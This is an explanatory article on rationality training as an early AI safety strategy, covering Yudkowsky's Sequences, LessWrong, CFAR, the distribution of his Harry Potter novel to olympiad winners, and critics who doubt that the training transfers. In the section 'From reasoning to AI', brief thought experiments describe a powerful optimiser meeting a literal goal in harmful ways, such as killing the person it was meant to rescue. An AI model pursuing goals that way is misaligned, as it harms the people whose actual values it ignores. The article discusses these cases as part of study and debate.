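# Rationality training as an early strategy for AI safety

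## Why people worried about AI set out to teach reasoning

Rationality training, as an AI safety strategy, means teaching people to reason better in the hope that they will then recognise the dangers of advanced AI and handle them well. A small circle of writers and researchers in the United States took up the idea in the late 2000s. They thought that machines far more capable than people could pose an existential risk, one that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's future, and they had trouble getting others to consider it.

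In 2008, Anna Salamon started work at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped to found and that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) estimated that perhaps twenty people in all were working on AI risk at that time, together doing the equivalent of maybe five full-time jobs. She remembered working very hard and feeling cut off from almost everyone else, because the danger "somehow couldn't register" with them.

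People who did hear the argument tended to dismiss it. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* quotes Jennifer Kahn of the New York Times, who reported in 2016 that Yudkowsky had found people "often dismissive" of AI risk and muddled in thinking about it. She also reported that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome this. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a columnist who had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 wrote that the conversation "didn't go well" and listed him among smart people who believe preposterous things.

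Yudkowsky responded by stepping back from the cause to teach his audience to reason better. In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), he wrote that after years of "bogging down" he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". In programming, to recurse is to solve a smaller task on which the larger one depends. The smaller task here was teaching epistemic rationality, which is forming beliefs that match the evidence, as distinct from instrumental rationality, which is being good at reaching one's goals. This grew into a wider practice of applied rationality, a set of techniques for reasoning and deciding better in daily life and work. Psychologists use the narrower term debiasing for any method meant to reduce a known, systematic error of judgment.

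### The diagnosis

Yudkowsky (2008) described the errors he had in mind in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. His draft dates from August 2006. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, he and Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias that November, so he had made the diagnosis before he wrote the essays that popularised it. The diagnosis is based on the heuristics and biases programme, research in experimental psychology on the shortcuts people use in making judgements and the regular errors these shortcuts cause.

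One of these errors is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. This is always wrong, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. Yudkowsky describes a test of this that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983. They told 125 students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled twenty times. Each student picked a sequence of colors and won $25 if it turned up on successive rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR.

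The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green roll added in front, so it can't appear unless the shorter one does too. From any given starting roll, the shorter sequence has a probability of (1/3)⁴ × 2/3, or about 0.82%, and the longer has two-thirds of that, about 0.55%. Yet 65% of the students bet on the longer one, presumably because it has more green in it and so looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

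A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) who heard Yudkowsky present the fallacy at a conference called it a ridiculous example, arguing that plausible does not mean probable. That is a reasonable objection to experiments in which people rank brief stories, because they may be judging which story is most coherent. It is a much weaker objection to the die experiment, because the students who chose the longer sequence had a smaller chance of winning, whatever they took "probable" to mean. Tversky and Kahneman also tested professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the probability of both that and a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's estimates were significantly higher.

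Yudkowsky worried about detailed reassurances. Suppose someone says a technology is safe because seven separate safeguards will all hold, each with a probability of 90%. If the safeguards are independent, the probability that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, which leaves about a 52% chance that at least one fails. People tend to overestimate the chance that every safeguard holds and underestimate the chance that any fails. He argued that human extinction is also the kind of event people underestimate, because it could happen in any of several ways.

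Scope neglect, the failure to care more when the stakes are larger, is the other error that matters most here. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would accept to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Yudkowsky cites a similar result for human lives: when researchers multiplied the stated death rate from drinking water by about 600, people were willing to pay about four times as much. The usual explanation is that people picture one typical victim and put a price on the feeling. If that is right, someone who hears that AI might kill everyone will feel only a little more than someone who hears of an ordinary disaster.

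Yudkowsky read the experiments as showing that people don't reason better once they grasp what is at stake. Large cash rewards commonly leave a bias in place, and simple warnings don't help much. In one experiment about a flood, about a quarter of those who did not know the outcome thought the city should have taken precautions. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent, and an instruction to avoid hindsight lowered that only to 56%. On this view, sounding the alarm about AI more loudly would not work, because the audience lacked a skill that had to be taught.

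Yudkowsky was extrapolating when he applied findings from experiments about things like birds and dice to the dismissal of AI risk, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about existential risk. He also offered a social explanation. In one experiment, 75% of people who were alone left the room to report smoke coming under a door, but only 10% did so when they sat with two of the experimenters' confederates who ignored it. If people ignore AI risk because everyone around them looks calm, different company may help them more than lessons in probability.

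Yudkowsky pointed out that a listener's bias does not make the danger real, and he told readers to address an opponent's factual errors before turning to psychology. The conjunction fallacy is as much a reason to doubt a detailed story of AI catastrophe as a detailed reassurance. He gave the example of his own earlier forecast, which put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. By 2008 he thought this "complete gibberish".

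A further problem, which Yudkowsky himself raised, is that teaching readers about another bias could make them slower to change their minds. Political scientists who tested students on gun control and affirmative action found that those who knew more about politics were more prone to biased evaluation, because they had more knowledge to use against arguments they disliked. Similarly, a person who learns a list of biases may use it only on other people. Training can therefore do harm, so a trial of it has to be able to detect harm as well as benefit.

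### The whole public or a small group

One proposal was to teach reasoning to everybody. In *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), Yudkowsky treated religion, which he regarded as an error, as a symptom of a low general standard of reasoning. He thought that raising this standard would correct many separate errors at once. He asked what one could teach that would lead students to give up religion without ever mentioning it. His list included the rules of evidence, the pressure to conform and the habit of repeating thoughts one has never examined, and he guessed that the basics would fit into a single undergraduate course.

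The essay does not mention AI, but *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, from the same month, argues that many causes need an audience that reasons a little better than usual, and that AI risk was an extreme case. It also argues that supporters of these causes could share the work of teaching. Yudkowsky accepted that many of the people he taught would support other causes.

*Raising the Sanity Waterline* also proposes a test, as a thought experiment. Students would learn general methods of reasoning without any hint about religion, and a survey five years later would compare them with a control group. The test is demanding because it comes long after the course and measures an outcome the lessons didn't address. But it counts loss of faith as success, so it measures better reasoning only if one already knows the right answer about religion. Similarly, if worrying about AI is taken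 as the sign of good reasoning, a course that merely persuades people to worry will pass.

In the essay, Yudkowsky was dismayed that a Nobel laureate such as Robert Aumann could be religious, and he put this down to a gap in what even the best scientists learn. But the example could equally be evidence that people who reason superbly in one field do not carry the skill into another, in which case a course might not help much.

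The other answer was to improve the reasoning of the few people who would work on the problem. Yudkowsky had suggested something similar near the end of the 2008 chapter. He wrote that a committee assessing a possible physics disaster should include someone who knows how judgment goes wrong, and that for maximum safety this person should also be a physicist. He doubted that a scholar of biases who could not read the equations would be able to check the physicists' work.

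Salamon later built an organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), partly on this second answer. CFAR ran workshops from 2012 and announced a turn towards AI safety in December 2016. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, Salamon (2016) wrote that the people it hoped to help included students in effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) and people who wanted to understand how thinking works "even in domains as confusing as AI safety". Her slogan was "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting". The Brier score measures how accurate someone's forecasts are, so the slogan means that CFAR put improving people's judgment ahead of spreading a message.

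### Five claims in a chain

In either version, the strategy works only if five things are true.

1. Training improves reasoning. To show this one needs trained people and comparable untrained people, a test with right answers, and preferably a gap of months between the course and the test.
2. The gain transfers to questions about AI. Transfer is the use of a trained skill on problems unlike those it was practised on. The evidence would be better performance on subjects the course never touched, and ideally on questions about AI that have since resolved.
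3. The training reaches people whose choices matter. This calls for records of who took part and what they went on to do: whether they ran laboratories, funded research, wrote policy or did the technical work.
4. It does so in time. One has to compare how long it takes to train people, and for them to reach positions of influence, with the dates at which the important decisions about AI fall.
5. Better judgment lowers the risk. The evidence would be a particular decision that someone made differently because of the training, along with a reason to think that the change made a catastrophe less likely.

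Teaching people to think clearly might not make AI safer. A person who learns to do so might conclude that the danger is small, or might get better at building powerful AI quickly.

Yudkowsky's lesson about conjunctions applies to his own plan. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, and partial success at some step could still do some good. But strong evidence for one claim, such as that a course improves test scores, leaves the other four unsettled. The two versions of the plan also face different difficulties. A campaign for the whole public has to spread widely enough, and soon enough, to improve the thinking of the few people with influence over AI. A workshop for AI researchers reaches the relevant people directly, but has to show that it improves their thinking about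 a subject where they seldom find out when they are wrong.

### Measuring whether training worked

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter describes an early attempt to train calibration, which is how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of are true. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question, such as total US egg production. If people were well calibrated, about 2% of the answers would fall outside their ranges. In the first experiment, 42.6% did. Alpert and Raiffa then gave a new group a set of questions, showed them their results, explained calibration at length and tested them again. The share of answers outside the ranges fell from 34% to 19%. By Yudkowsky's account, this was a real improvement, but people were still far too sure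 of themselves. The result supports the claim that training can help, but it is little evidence of whether the skill transfers to other kinds of questions, because both tests used the same kind.

Calibration alone is not enough to make a good forecaster. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and not much use. The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared error of probability forecasts, averaged over questions, and lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, write the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The error is (p − o)². Suppose Ruth and Omar answer the same three questions:

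| Question | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Her squared error | Omar's forecast | His squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 |
| Second | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Third | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | | 0.07 | | 0.27 |

Omar was exactly right twice, but his one confident miss still gives him a worse score than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to everything.

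This version of the score runs from 0 to 1. An older version runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". On the first question, Ruth gave 90% to yes and 10% to no, so her error is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. For yes-or-no questions, adding both errors always doubles the score, so Ruth's average becomes 0.14, Omar's becomes 0.54, and answering 50% every time scores 0.50. A score of 0.25 is therefore respectable on the older scale but no better than answering 50% every time on the newer one, so readers need to know which scale each study used before comparing results.

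No one can compute a Brier score for forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be alive to do so if it happened. Evidence that better forecasting carries over to AI risk therefore has to come from related questions whose outcomes people can observe.

Even a good measure can mislead if the trained and untrained people already differed before the training because of who chose to take part. This is called a selection effect. For example, a blog about reasoning might have 200 readers. Forty are keen and would average 15 out of 20 on a reasoning test, while the other 160 would average 10. The forty keen readers sign up for a workshop that teaches them nothing. Afterwards they still average 15 and the others still average 10, and the organisers report the existing five-point difference as a gain.

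A test before the workshop would reveal this, since the graduates scored 15 then too. But before-and-after scores can also mislead, because people often do better on a second test just from practice. A more reliable method is to admit twenty of the forty applicants by lottery and test all forty later. Both groups were equally keen, so any difference between their scores comes from the workshop or from chance.

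Organisers can also add to the selection effect. Salamon wrote that in CFAR's earlier years she judged which guests most deserved attention and should be invited back largely by whether they might do good work on AI safety, donate, or spread the group's culture. If many of those guests later took jobs in AI safety, that would partly reflect how she chose them, as well as anything the classes taught them.

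## The Sequences and LessWrong

The first large body of teaching material from this plan was a series of blog essays that readers call the Sequences. Yudkowsky wrote them between 2006 and 2009, first on Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the forum he started in 2009. Rob Bensinger explains in *Original Sequences* that the collection got its name because about half of the essays belonged to series on a common theme. An edited version with slightly fewer than 365 essays came out as an ebook in 2015 and is online as *Rationality: A-Z*.

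*Rat Traps* (Sheon Han, 2024), an essay on the writing that grew up around Yudkowsky, traces the whole genre to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, a group blog about cognitive biases. On LessWrong, readers could publish their own essays and vote on each other's, and the votes added up to a score called karma. In *Go Forth and Create the Art!*, the closing essay, published in April 2009, Yudkowsky wrote that every community he had built before fell apart once he turned his attention elsewhere, and he hoped karma would prevent that. He asked readers to use the methods in their own work and report what they learned. He also listed what was missing, including ways to overcome weakness of will, coordinate groups, teach the skills and check that anyone had acquired them.

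### Three of the methods

In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky tells readers to ask what each of their beliefs leads them to expect. In one example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One says yes, because the air vibrates, and the other says no, because nobody hears it. Both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up a crash, so they disagree only about what "sound" means. A belief that fits whatever happens is worse, because it looks like knowledge. Early chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. Yudkowsky objects that they could use it to explain any result afterward, but not to predict what a fire would do. By the same rule, someone who says that an AI system is safe should be able to name something they would expect to see if it weren't.

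*The Bottom Line* is about writing the conclusion only after the evidence. In its example, two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one contains a diamond. Signs on the boxes give some evidence of which one. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with every sign that favours B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then works out the probability that box B contains the diamond.

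Suppose, for illustration, that there are six independent signs, three that each double the odds on B and three that each double the odds on A. An inquirer who starts from even odds and counts all six ends at 50%, because the signs cancel out. A buyer who reads only the arguer's page sees just the three signs for B and arrives at odds of 8 to 1, or about 89%. The arguer said nothing false, and he could have written an equally good page for A if its owner had hired him. Yudkowsky argues that people do this in their own heads. Once someone has settled on a conclusion for some other reason, the arguments they find for it afterwards don't make it any more likely to be true.

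*Your Strength as a Rationalist* illustrates noticing confusion with one of Yudkowsky's own mistakes. Someone in an internet chat room asked for advice about a friend who had called an ambulance for chest pains. The paramedics had supposedly told the friend it was nothing and left, and now the pains were getting worse. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had read that paramedics always take people to hospital. He found a way to fit the story to what he knew, though the explanation felt forced. The friend turned out to have made the story up. Yudkowsky concluded that he should have treated the forced feeling as a warning that either his picture of the world was wrong or the story was false, since someone who can explain a false story as easily as a true one cannot tell them apart.

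All three methods rest on a piece of arithmetic that Yudkowsky calls conservation of expected evidence. Let H be a claim and E the result of some test. Then

P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

A person's confidence in a claim before a test has to equal the average of the confidence they might have after it, weighted by how likely each result is. Say a person is 60% sure of a claim, thinks there is a 90% chance the test will support it, and would then be 64% sure. If the test goes the other way, their confidence has to fall to 24%, because 0.9 × 64% + 0.1 × 24% = 60%. So nobody can plan a test that is bound to raise their confidence. If a person would take a laboratory accident as proof that AI is dangerous, they have to take a long run without accidents as at least some evidence that it isn't.

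### From reasoning to AI

Yudkowsky had worked out these techniques for his own projects, mainly in AI, and the essays eventually return to AI. The edited collection begins with belief and evidence, then covers self-deception. Its third part turns to evolution, which Yudkowsky uses as an example of a process that produces intricate designs without thinking anything like a person.

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* connects rationality to AI safety. Some biologists once expected evolution to make predators limit their own breeding so that they wouldn't eat all their prey. Yudkowsky thought they had written the bottom line first, picking an outcome that seemed harmonious to them and then looking for a reason why evolution would produce it. When an experimenter later bred beetles by selecting the groups with the smallest populations, the beetles kept their numbers down by eating eggs and larvae,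 not by breeding less. The lesson for AI is that one can't predict how a powerful optimiser will reach its target by asking how a decent person would.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about stated goals in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a machine that can make any outcome he specifies more likely. He asks for her to be far from the building, and an explosion throws her body clear of it. He could add that she must be alive and unhurt, but he cares about many more things than he realises. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving out even one value could ruin the future. An AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might fill the universe with a single pleasant experience, replayed for ever.

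These are thought experiments, and Yudkowsky wrote them before there were AI systems to test them on. Including them in the collection also makes its effect hard to judge. A reader who is worried about AI after finishing several hundred essays may have learned to weigh evidence better, or may simply have spent months reading a persuasive writer who was worried about AI. A course that taught the general methods without mentioning AI would have been a cleaner test, much like the one Yudkowsky had proposed for religion.

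### Doubts about verification

On 15 March 2009, Yudkowsky published two essays about how the project could go wrong. *Schools Proliferating Without Evidence* used psychotherapy as a cautionary example, drawing on a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. By Yudkowsky's account, patients who saw a therapist recovered faster than those who did nothing, but no faster than those who spent the same time talking to a randomly chosen professor from another field. Researchers had found no detectable difference between the schools of therapy and no gain from years of experience. New schools multiplied anyway, because a founder could win followers with charisma and a good story. Yudkowsky noted that Dawes was writing in the 1980s and that he himself had heard of better evidence for cognitive behavioural therapy.

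The comparison with the professor is the useful part for anyone who teaches reasoning. A forum or workshop might help people through company and a sense of purpose, whatever the lessons contain. If researchers compare its members only with people who got nothing, they will attribute the whole benefit to the lessons.

In *Three Levels of Rationality Verification*, published the same day, Yudkowsky sorted possible tests of rationality by what they are good for. A reputational test checks a teacher's skill in practice, as when a martial arts master fights masters from other schools. It exposes frauds, but it can't show which part of the training made the difference. An experimental test lets researchers compare two teaching methods by giving it to a hundred students randomly assigned to each. An organisational test has to be good enough for deciding whom to hire or certify, so it must be hard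 to game by studying for it.

An experimental test can be much noisier than an organisational one because it compares group averages rather than individuals. Suppose luck typically moves each person's score on a reasoning test by 10 points in either direction, and a course adds 5. One student's score wouldn't show whether the course had worked for her. But in a comparison of two groups of 100, luck would typically move the difference between the averages by only about 10 × √(2/100), or 1.4 points, so a gain of 5 would stand out. A measure could therefore show that a course works and still be useless for picking out the people with the best judgment, which someone staffing an AI safety project would want to do.

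Yudkowsky asked readers for ideas, and the post drew 247 comments. The LessWrong wiki entry *Rationality Verification* calls the question "possibly the single largest problem" for anyone who wants to train people systematically.

### "It's Not That Great"

A few weeks later, Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular writers, raised a more basic doubt in *Extreme Rationality: It's Not That Great* (2009). He accepted that going from hopeless irrationality to the ordinary good sense of an intelligent, scientifically literate person helps enormously, but asked what anyone gained by going further with the techniques of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Here he counted only practical benefits such as money, status and scientific discovery.

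Alexander's evidence was a thread in which another user, Vladimir Nesov, had invited people to list the good effects on their lives. Only a handful answered, and most of what they listed wasn't very practical. Salamon, who gave one of the better lists, was surprised that there were so few, since placebo effects and coincidence alone should have produced some. Alexander added that people who had spent so long studying would want to believe it had helped. He guessed that the correlation between this kind of rationality and success in life was nearer 0.1 than 1. At 0.1, differences in rationality would account for about 1% of the variation in success, because that share is the square of the correlation.

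He suggested, among other explanations, that most people lack willpower more than good judgment, so improving their judgment changes little. He also thought they already reason well enough about their own affairs, even if they reason badly about politics or religion. He proposed that readers count their conscious decisions for a week or a month and note how often the special techniques might have changed the result. After a few days of doing this himself, he had found almost no such cases.

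An early commenter replied to Alexander with a list of decisions that people get predictably wrong, such as training for years for a well-paid job without checking the odds of getting it or what it pays on average. Another reader answered that a reminder would work almost as well, and that reading the comment took a tiny fraction of the time needed to read the whole site. The first commenter said that the list was only a sample, and that learning the pattern behind it ought to be better than memorising cases. Someone objected that learning about rationality doesn't necessarily help people see where they are being irrational. Nobody in the thread had data that could settle whether the training transfers in this way.

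Yudkowsky replied that he had developed the techniques to solve his own problem in AI and could not have done his job without them. Alexander didn't dispute that, but he thought it made Yudkowsky a poor test case, because someone trying to understand and build a rational mind has a practical use for the philosophy of rationality that a doctor mostly lacks. If Alexander was right, his scepticism counts less against the AI safety strategy than it seems to. AI risk research could be an unusual field in which the material is directly useful, even if it does little for most careers. He also said he had got "countless clarity-of-mind benefits" from the essays, and such benefits are closer than money to what the strategy needed. But that is one reader's impression, with the same weaknesses as the answers to Nesov's thread.

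When other commenters pressed him, Alexander became more specific. He guessed that a class in applied statistics and common biases could raise performance in some fields by 10–20% for people who really understood it, with most of the gain in the first year. He gave a 50% chance that a year of weekly rationality classes would raise average income by 10% among people randomly assigned to them. He would have said much the same about other self-improvement courses.

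Yudkowsky had already conceded part of the case in *Incremental Progress and the Valley*. The proofs that probability theory gives the best results apply to a perfect reasoner. There is no proof that a flawed reasoner who becomes slightly less flawed will do better, and the first steps, such as giving up a comforting belief, can be painful. Judging from his own experience, he expected things to improve for those who kept going, but he did not guarantee that any given person would get that far.

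Commenting on a reply to Alexander by the user badger (2009), Yudkowsky wondered whether people might have to read all this material at 15 and grow up with it to get the full benefit. A reader who was 15 in spring 2009 is about 32 in 2026. If he was right, the training would produce its best people only after much of the important work on AI had begun.

### What readers' accounts can show

Many people who work on AI safety say the Sequences helped bring them to the field, often along with Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. A survey of everyone in the field could measure how common this is.

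Counting the AI safety researchers who name the Sequences as their reason for entering the field doesn't show how many would have entered it anyway. If 30 out of 100 name them, all 30 might otherwise have become ordinary programmers, or all 30 might already have been the kind of person who reads hundreds of essays about thinking and enjoys speculating about intelligent machines, and would have found the subject by another route within a year. Asking them whether they would have come anyway doesn't help much, because they can only guess.

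Even if the essays brought people into AI safety, they may not have done so by improving anyone's reasoning. Someone who first read about AI risk on LessWrong may have needed only to hear of it. That would still be a success of a kind for the strategy, but a pamphlet might have had the same effect. A survey of AI safety researchers also leaves out everyone who read the essays and decided that the danger was small, or went on to build AI faster, and the number of such readers matters for judging the essays' effect on a typical reader.

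Testing readers' skills avoids relying on their memory, but it does not remove selection effects. People who have read LessWrong for five years might be better calibrated than newcomers only because the poorly calibrated lost interest and left, so researchers would also have to track those who leave.

### Outside critics and the site since 2009

An economist writing for Econlib (2017) thought the community's methods worked but that it was wrong about AI. He judged its views more likely to be true than those of any other community he knew. But he named two blind spots, one of which was "credulous openness" to what he called sci-fi scenarios, including the singularity. His view is awkward for the strategy because he praised the training but rejected the conclusion it was supposed to lead to. He also based his judgment of the community's accuracy on impression rather than scores.

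Other critics have accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence. In a long series on quantum mechanics, he argues for the many-worlds interpretation, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. *Rationality: A-Z* describes the controversy as a "proving ground" for his ideas about evidence. Physicists still disagree about the question, so a student who comes to share Yudkowsky's view can't tell whether she has reasoned well or followed her teacher. The writer Chris Hallquist accepted that many-worlds is a reasonable position, but complained that Yudkowsky had not told readers to look into other views. Alexander addressed this complaint in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*. At the end of the Sequences, Yudkowsky did give readers a general warning not to get all their rationality from one author, and he called the idea of a science that draws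 on a single person "strictly an idiom of cults".

Specialists have been dissatisfied with how Yudkowsky deals with existing scholarship. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems", but he had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory and thought his account wrong. Schwarz works on decision theory, and Yudkowsky regards it as his own main field. The Sequences also took much of their psychology from published research. Soon after Yudkowsky finished them, psychologists began to find that many published results did not hold up when they repeated the experiments. Studies of priming, in which a stray word or image is supposed to change how people behave, did especially badly. One of the essays is about priming, and readers who had learned to see priming everywhere had learned something false.

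Han admired the early essays and thought the best of the writers who followed Yudkowsky were good at passing on knowledge. But by 2024 he found the community insular, citing its own blogs and a small canon of books, often rediscovering ideas that academics already knew, and writing in jargon that put outsiders off. His example was a recent post by Yudkowsky on universal basic income that hardly engaged with research on the subject. If Han is right, this hurts the public version of the strategy more than the version aimed at a few researchers, because essays full of unfamiliar jargon are unlikely to change outsiders' minds about AI.

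Han also gives evidence on the other side, recalling that the community grasped how serious COVID-19 would be while most people were still playing it down. This is better evidence of transfer than anything in Nesov's thread, because the essays never covered the question and the outcome is known. But it is a single case, which people remember because the community was right, and a fair count would include its false alarms.

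The main defence of LessWrong is that it brought together people who went on to work on AI safety. *Rationality: A-Z* describes its essays as an introduction to the ideas behind MIRI, CFAR and much of effective altruism. Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, counts early LessWrong among the most productive intellectual environments because it encouraged unusual thinking. Even if its training didn't work, LessWrong could still have been valuable because the few people who worried about AI in the late 2000s had trouble finding each other.

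It is harder to say whether the gathering made the world safer. Han writes that someone who followed these blogs could watch the group that became Anthropic come together. Anthropic presents safety as its purpose and also builds some of the most capable AI models. People will count the company for or against LessWrong depending on whether they think its safety research outweighs its part in the AI race.

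LessWrong was quiet for several years in the mid-2010s. A new team rebuilt it in 2017 and 2018 and set up the AI Alignment Forum alongside it for technical research. Users still argue about whether the original project worked. In June 2026, seventeen years after Alexander's post, one published *Extreme Rationality: Still Not That Great*.

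## Fiction, popular books and online courses for a wide public

Few people will read several hundred essays about reasoning, and Yudkowsky was already trying fiction while LessWrong was new. He published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online in 122 chapters between February 2010 and March 2015. In his version, a scientist raised the orphaned Harry, who arrives at the school of magic wanting to know how magic works. According to the description on LessWrong, this Harry reasons about as well as Yudkowsky did at eighteen.

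The novel teaches by showing characters reason well or badly. On the train to school, Harry sets Hermione a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and she can propose other sets of three and hear whether they fit. She tries sets that go up by two, gets a yes each time and announces that as the rule. The real rule is any three numbers in increasing order. She had tested only sets that she expected to fit, so she could not find out that she was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed her mistake, because it fits the real rule but not hers.

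Later, Harry suggests that a wizard needs two copies of a single gene variant. Two parents with one copy each would then have a magical child about a quarter of the time (½ × ½). His classmate Draco looks for such families to test the idea.

The novel was very popular. Readers had left nearly 33,000 reviews on FanFiction.net by early 2017, according to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, an entry in the fan fiction wiki Fanlore. In *HP*, Gwern fitted statistical models to the review counts and predicted that the novel would match a rival story's count within five years. These counts measure the novel's popularity but don't show whether readers got better at puzzles like Wason's.

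The novel also worked as an advertisement. According to Fanlore, the author's notes on a mirror site promoted the Singularity Institute and CFAR. Like the Sequences, the novel could therefore have brought readers into AI safety without improving their reasoning.

### Books for olympiad winners

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a list of grants from a charitable fund in the effective altruism movement, includes a recommended grant of $28,000 to Mikhail Yagudin. He wanted to give printed copies of the novel to medallists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), two school competitions. The organisers would hand them out as prizes to about 650 people, at a cost of about $43 per person.

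Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who made the case for the grant, argued that the novel lets readers follow a mind that forms a hypothesis, makes a prediction and drops the hypothesis when the prediction fails. He also said that many of the best people working on humanity's long-term future had come to that work through the novel, including some of that round's applicants and grant-makers. He thought the contestants were very able and young enough to change course. He considered the team the weakest part of the case, because he didn't know Yagudin.

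The testimony from grant-makers is weak evidence, because people whom the novel had moved were unusually likely to end up on the committee.

One critic replied that the grant "feels right but lacks evidence and careful analysis". He said that several books about effective altruism were cheaper and more relevant, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would cost nothing. He also doubted that people who had just won medals in mathematics needed lessons in reasoning.

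Habryka answered that he didn't want to recruit anyone, and that it would be wrong to press school students to join a movement. The organisers had read the novel and liked it, and would not have handed out the other books. He had also taken part in summer programmes for olympiad students and thought those students lacked the skills the novel teaches. His reply answers the complaint about cheaper books well, but leaves the complaint about evidence mostly unanswered, since he offered his own observations rather than test results.

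The Long-Term Future Fund never paid the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's grants, and a private donor provided the money before the Centre decided.

The 650 contestants were too few for a lottery to give better evidence of the novel's effect. Suppose half of them got the novel, and that 1% of contestants go into AI safety without it and 2% with it. About three people in one group and six or seven in the other would then go into AI safety, and a gap of three could easily arise by chance. The organisers would have needed several thousand contestants, or an outcome that is easier to detect, such as a score on a reasoning test a year later.

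A separate Russian project came closer to those numbers. Its organisers raised money from the public to print 21,000 copies, and from December 2022 they sent some to olympiad winners who asked for them. They collected contact details for about 1,500 current and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. When one of the organisers appealed for help years later, the only follow-up with these students had been one email about a fellowship. An IMO medallist replied that the novel had partly led him into AI safety. Another saw no value in giving it to potential researchers.

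### Attitude and practice

Julia Galef, who helped found CFAR, recalls in the introduction to *The Scout Mindset* (2021) that when she started in 2009 she expected to teach probability, logic and cognitive biases. After several years of the work, she came to doubt that people mainly needed lessons in reasoning. She contrasts a soldier, who defends what he already believes, with a scout, who wants an accurate map even if it shows something unwelcome. The publisher, Little, Brown, describes what she teaches as "a handful of emotional skills, habits, and ways of looking at the world".

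In a page of notes on Galef's *The Scout Mindset*, Matuschak contrasts her view with that of writers who imagine that people will think clearly once someone has explained their biases to them. If Galef is right, the AI safety strategy was partly wrong about its audience. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI may understand probability well and still not want to find out that the work is dangerous.

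The book does contain techniques, including a way to put a number on a vague feeling of confidence. Someone who wonders how likely a company is to delay its next AI model imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize. One pays out if the company delays, and the other if she draws the single winning ball from a box of four. If she prefers the box, she thinks the delay is less than 25% likely. She then changes the number of balls until she has no preference.

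Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, asked whether the case for scouts was just "evidence-less cheerleading" for Galef's own side. He thought she had avoided this by granting that both mindsets have their uses and arguing that people currently lean too far towards the soldier mindset. But her evidence is mostly examples, because she spent months reading the research on self-serving reasoning, found most of it poor, and decided to collect cases instead. Cases can show what a scout does but not how often it helps, since an author who looks for admirable scouts will find them. Millions of people have watched Galef's 2016 talk on the same idea, which again shows only that people are interested in it.

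Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician and entrepreneur, put more emphasis on practice. His website, Clearer Thinking, offers dozens of free interactive lessons on subjects such as sunk costs, as well as an app for practising calibration on quiz questions. By its own count, the site has an audience in the hundreds of thousands.

Greenberg also wrote a paper in 2018 on how such an app should score its users' forecasts. Forecasters usually want a proper scoring rule, under which people expect their best score when they report what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. Someone who is 70% sure and says so can expect an error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while claiming to be 100% sure raises the expected error to 0.30. A simpler rule that measures the distance between forecast and outcome would reward the exaggeration, because the expected error would be 0.42 for reporting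 70% and only 0.30 for claiming 100%. Greenberg worried that proper rules can confuse beginners, and he designed alternatives that they would find more intuitive.

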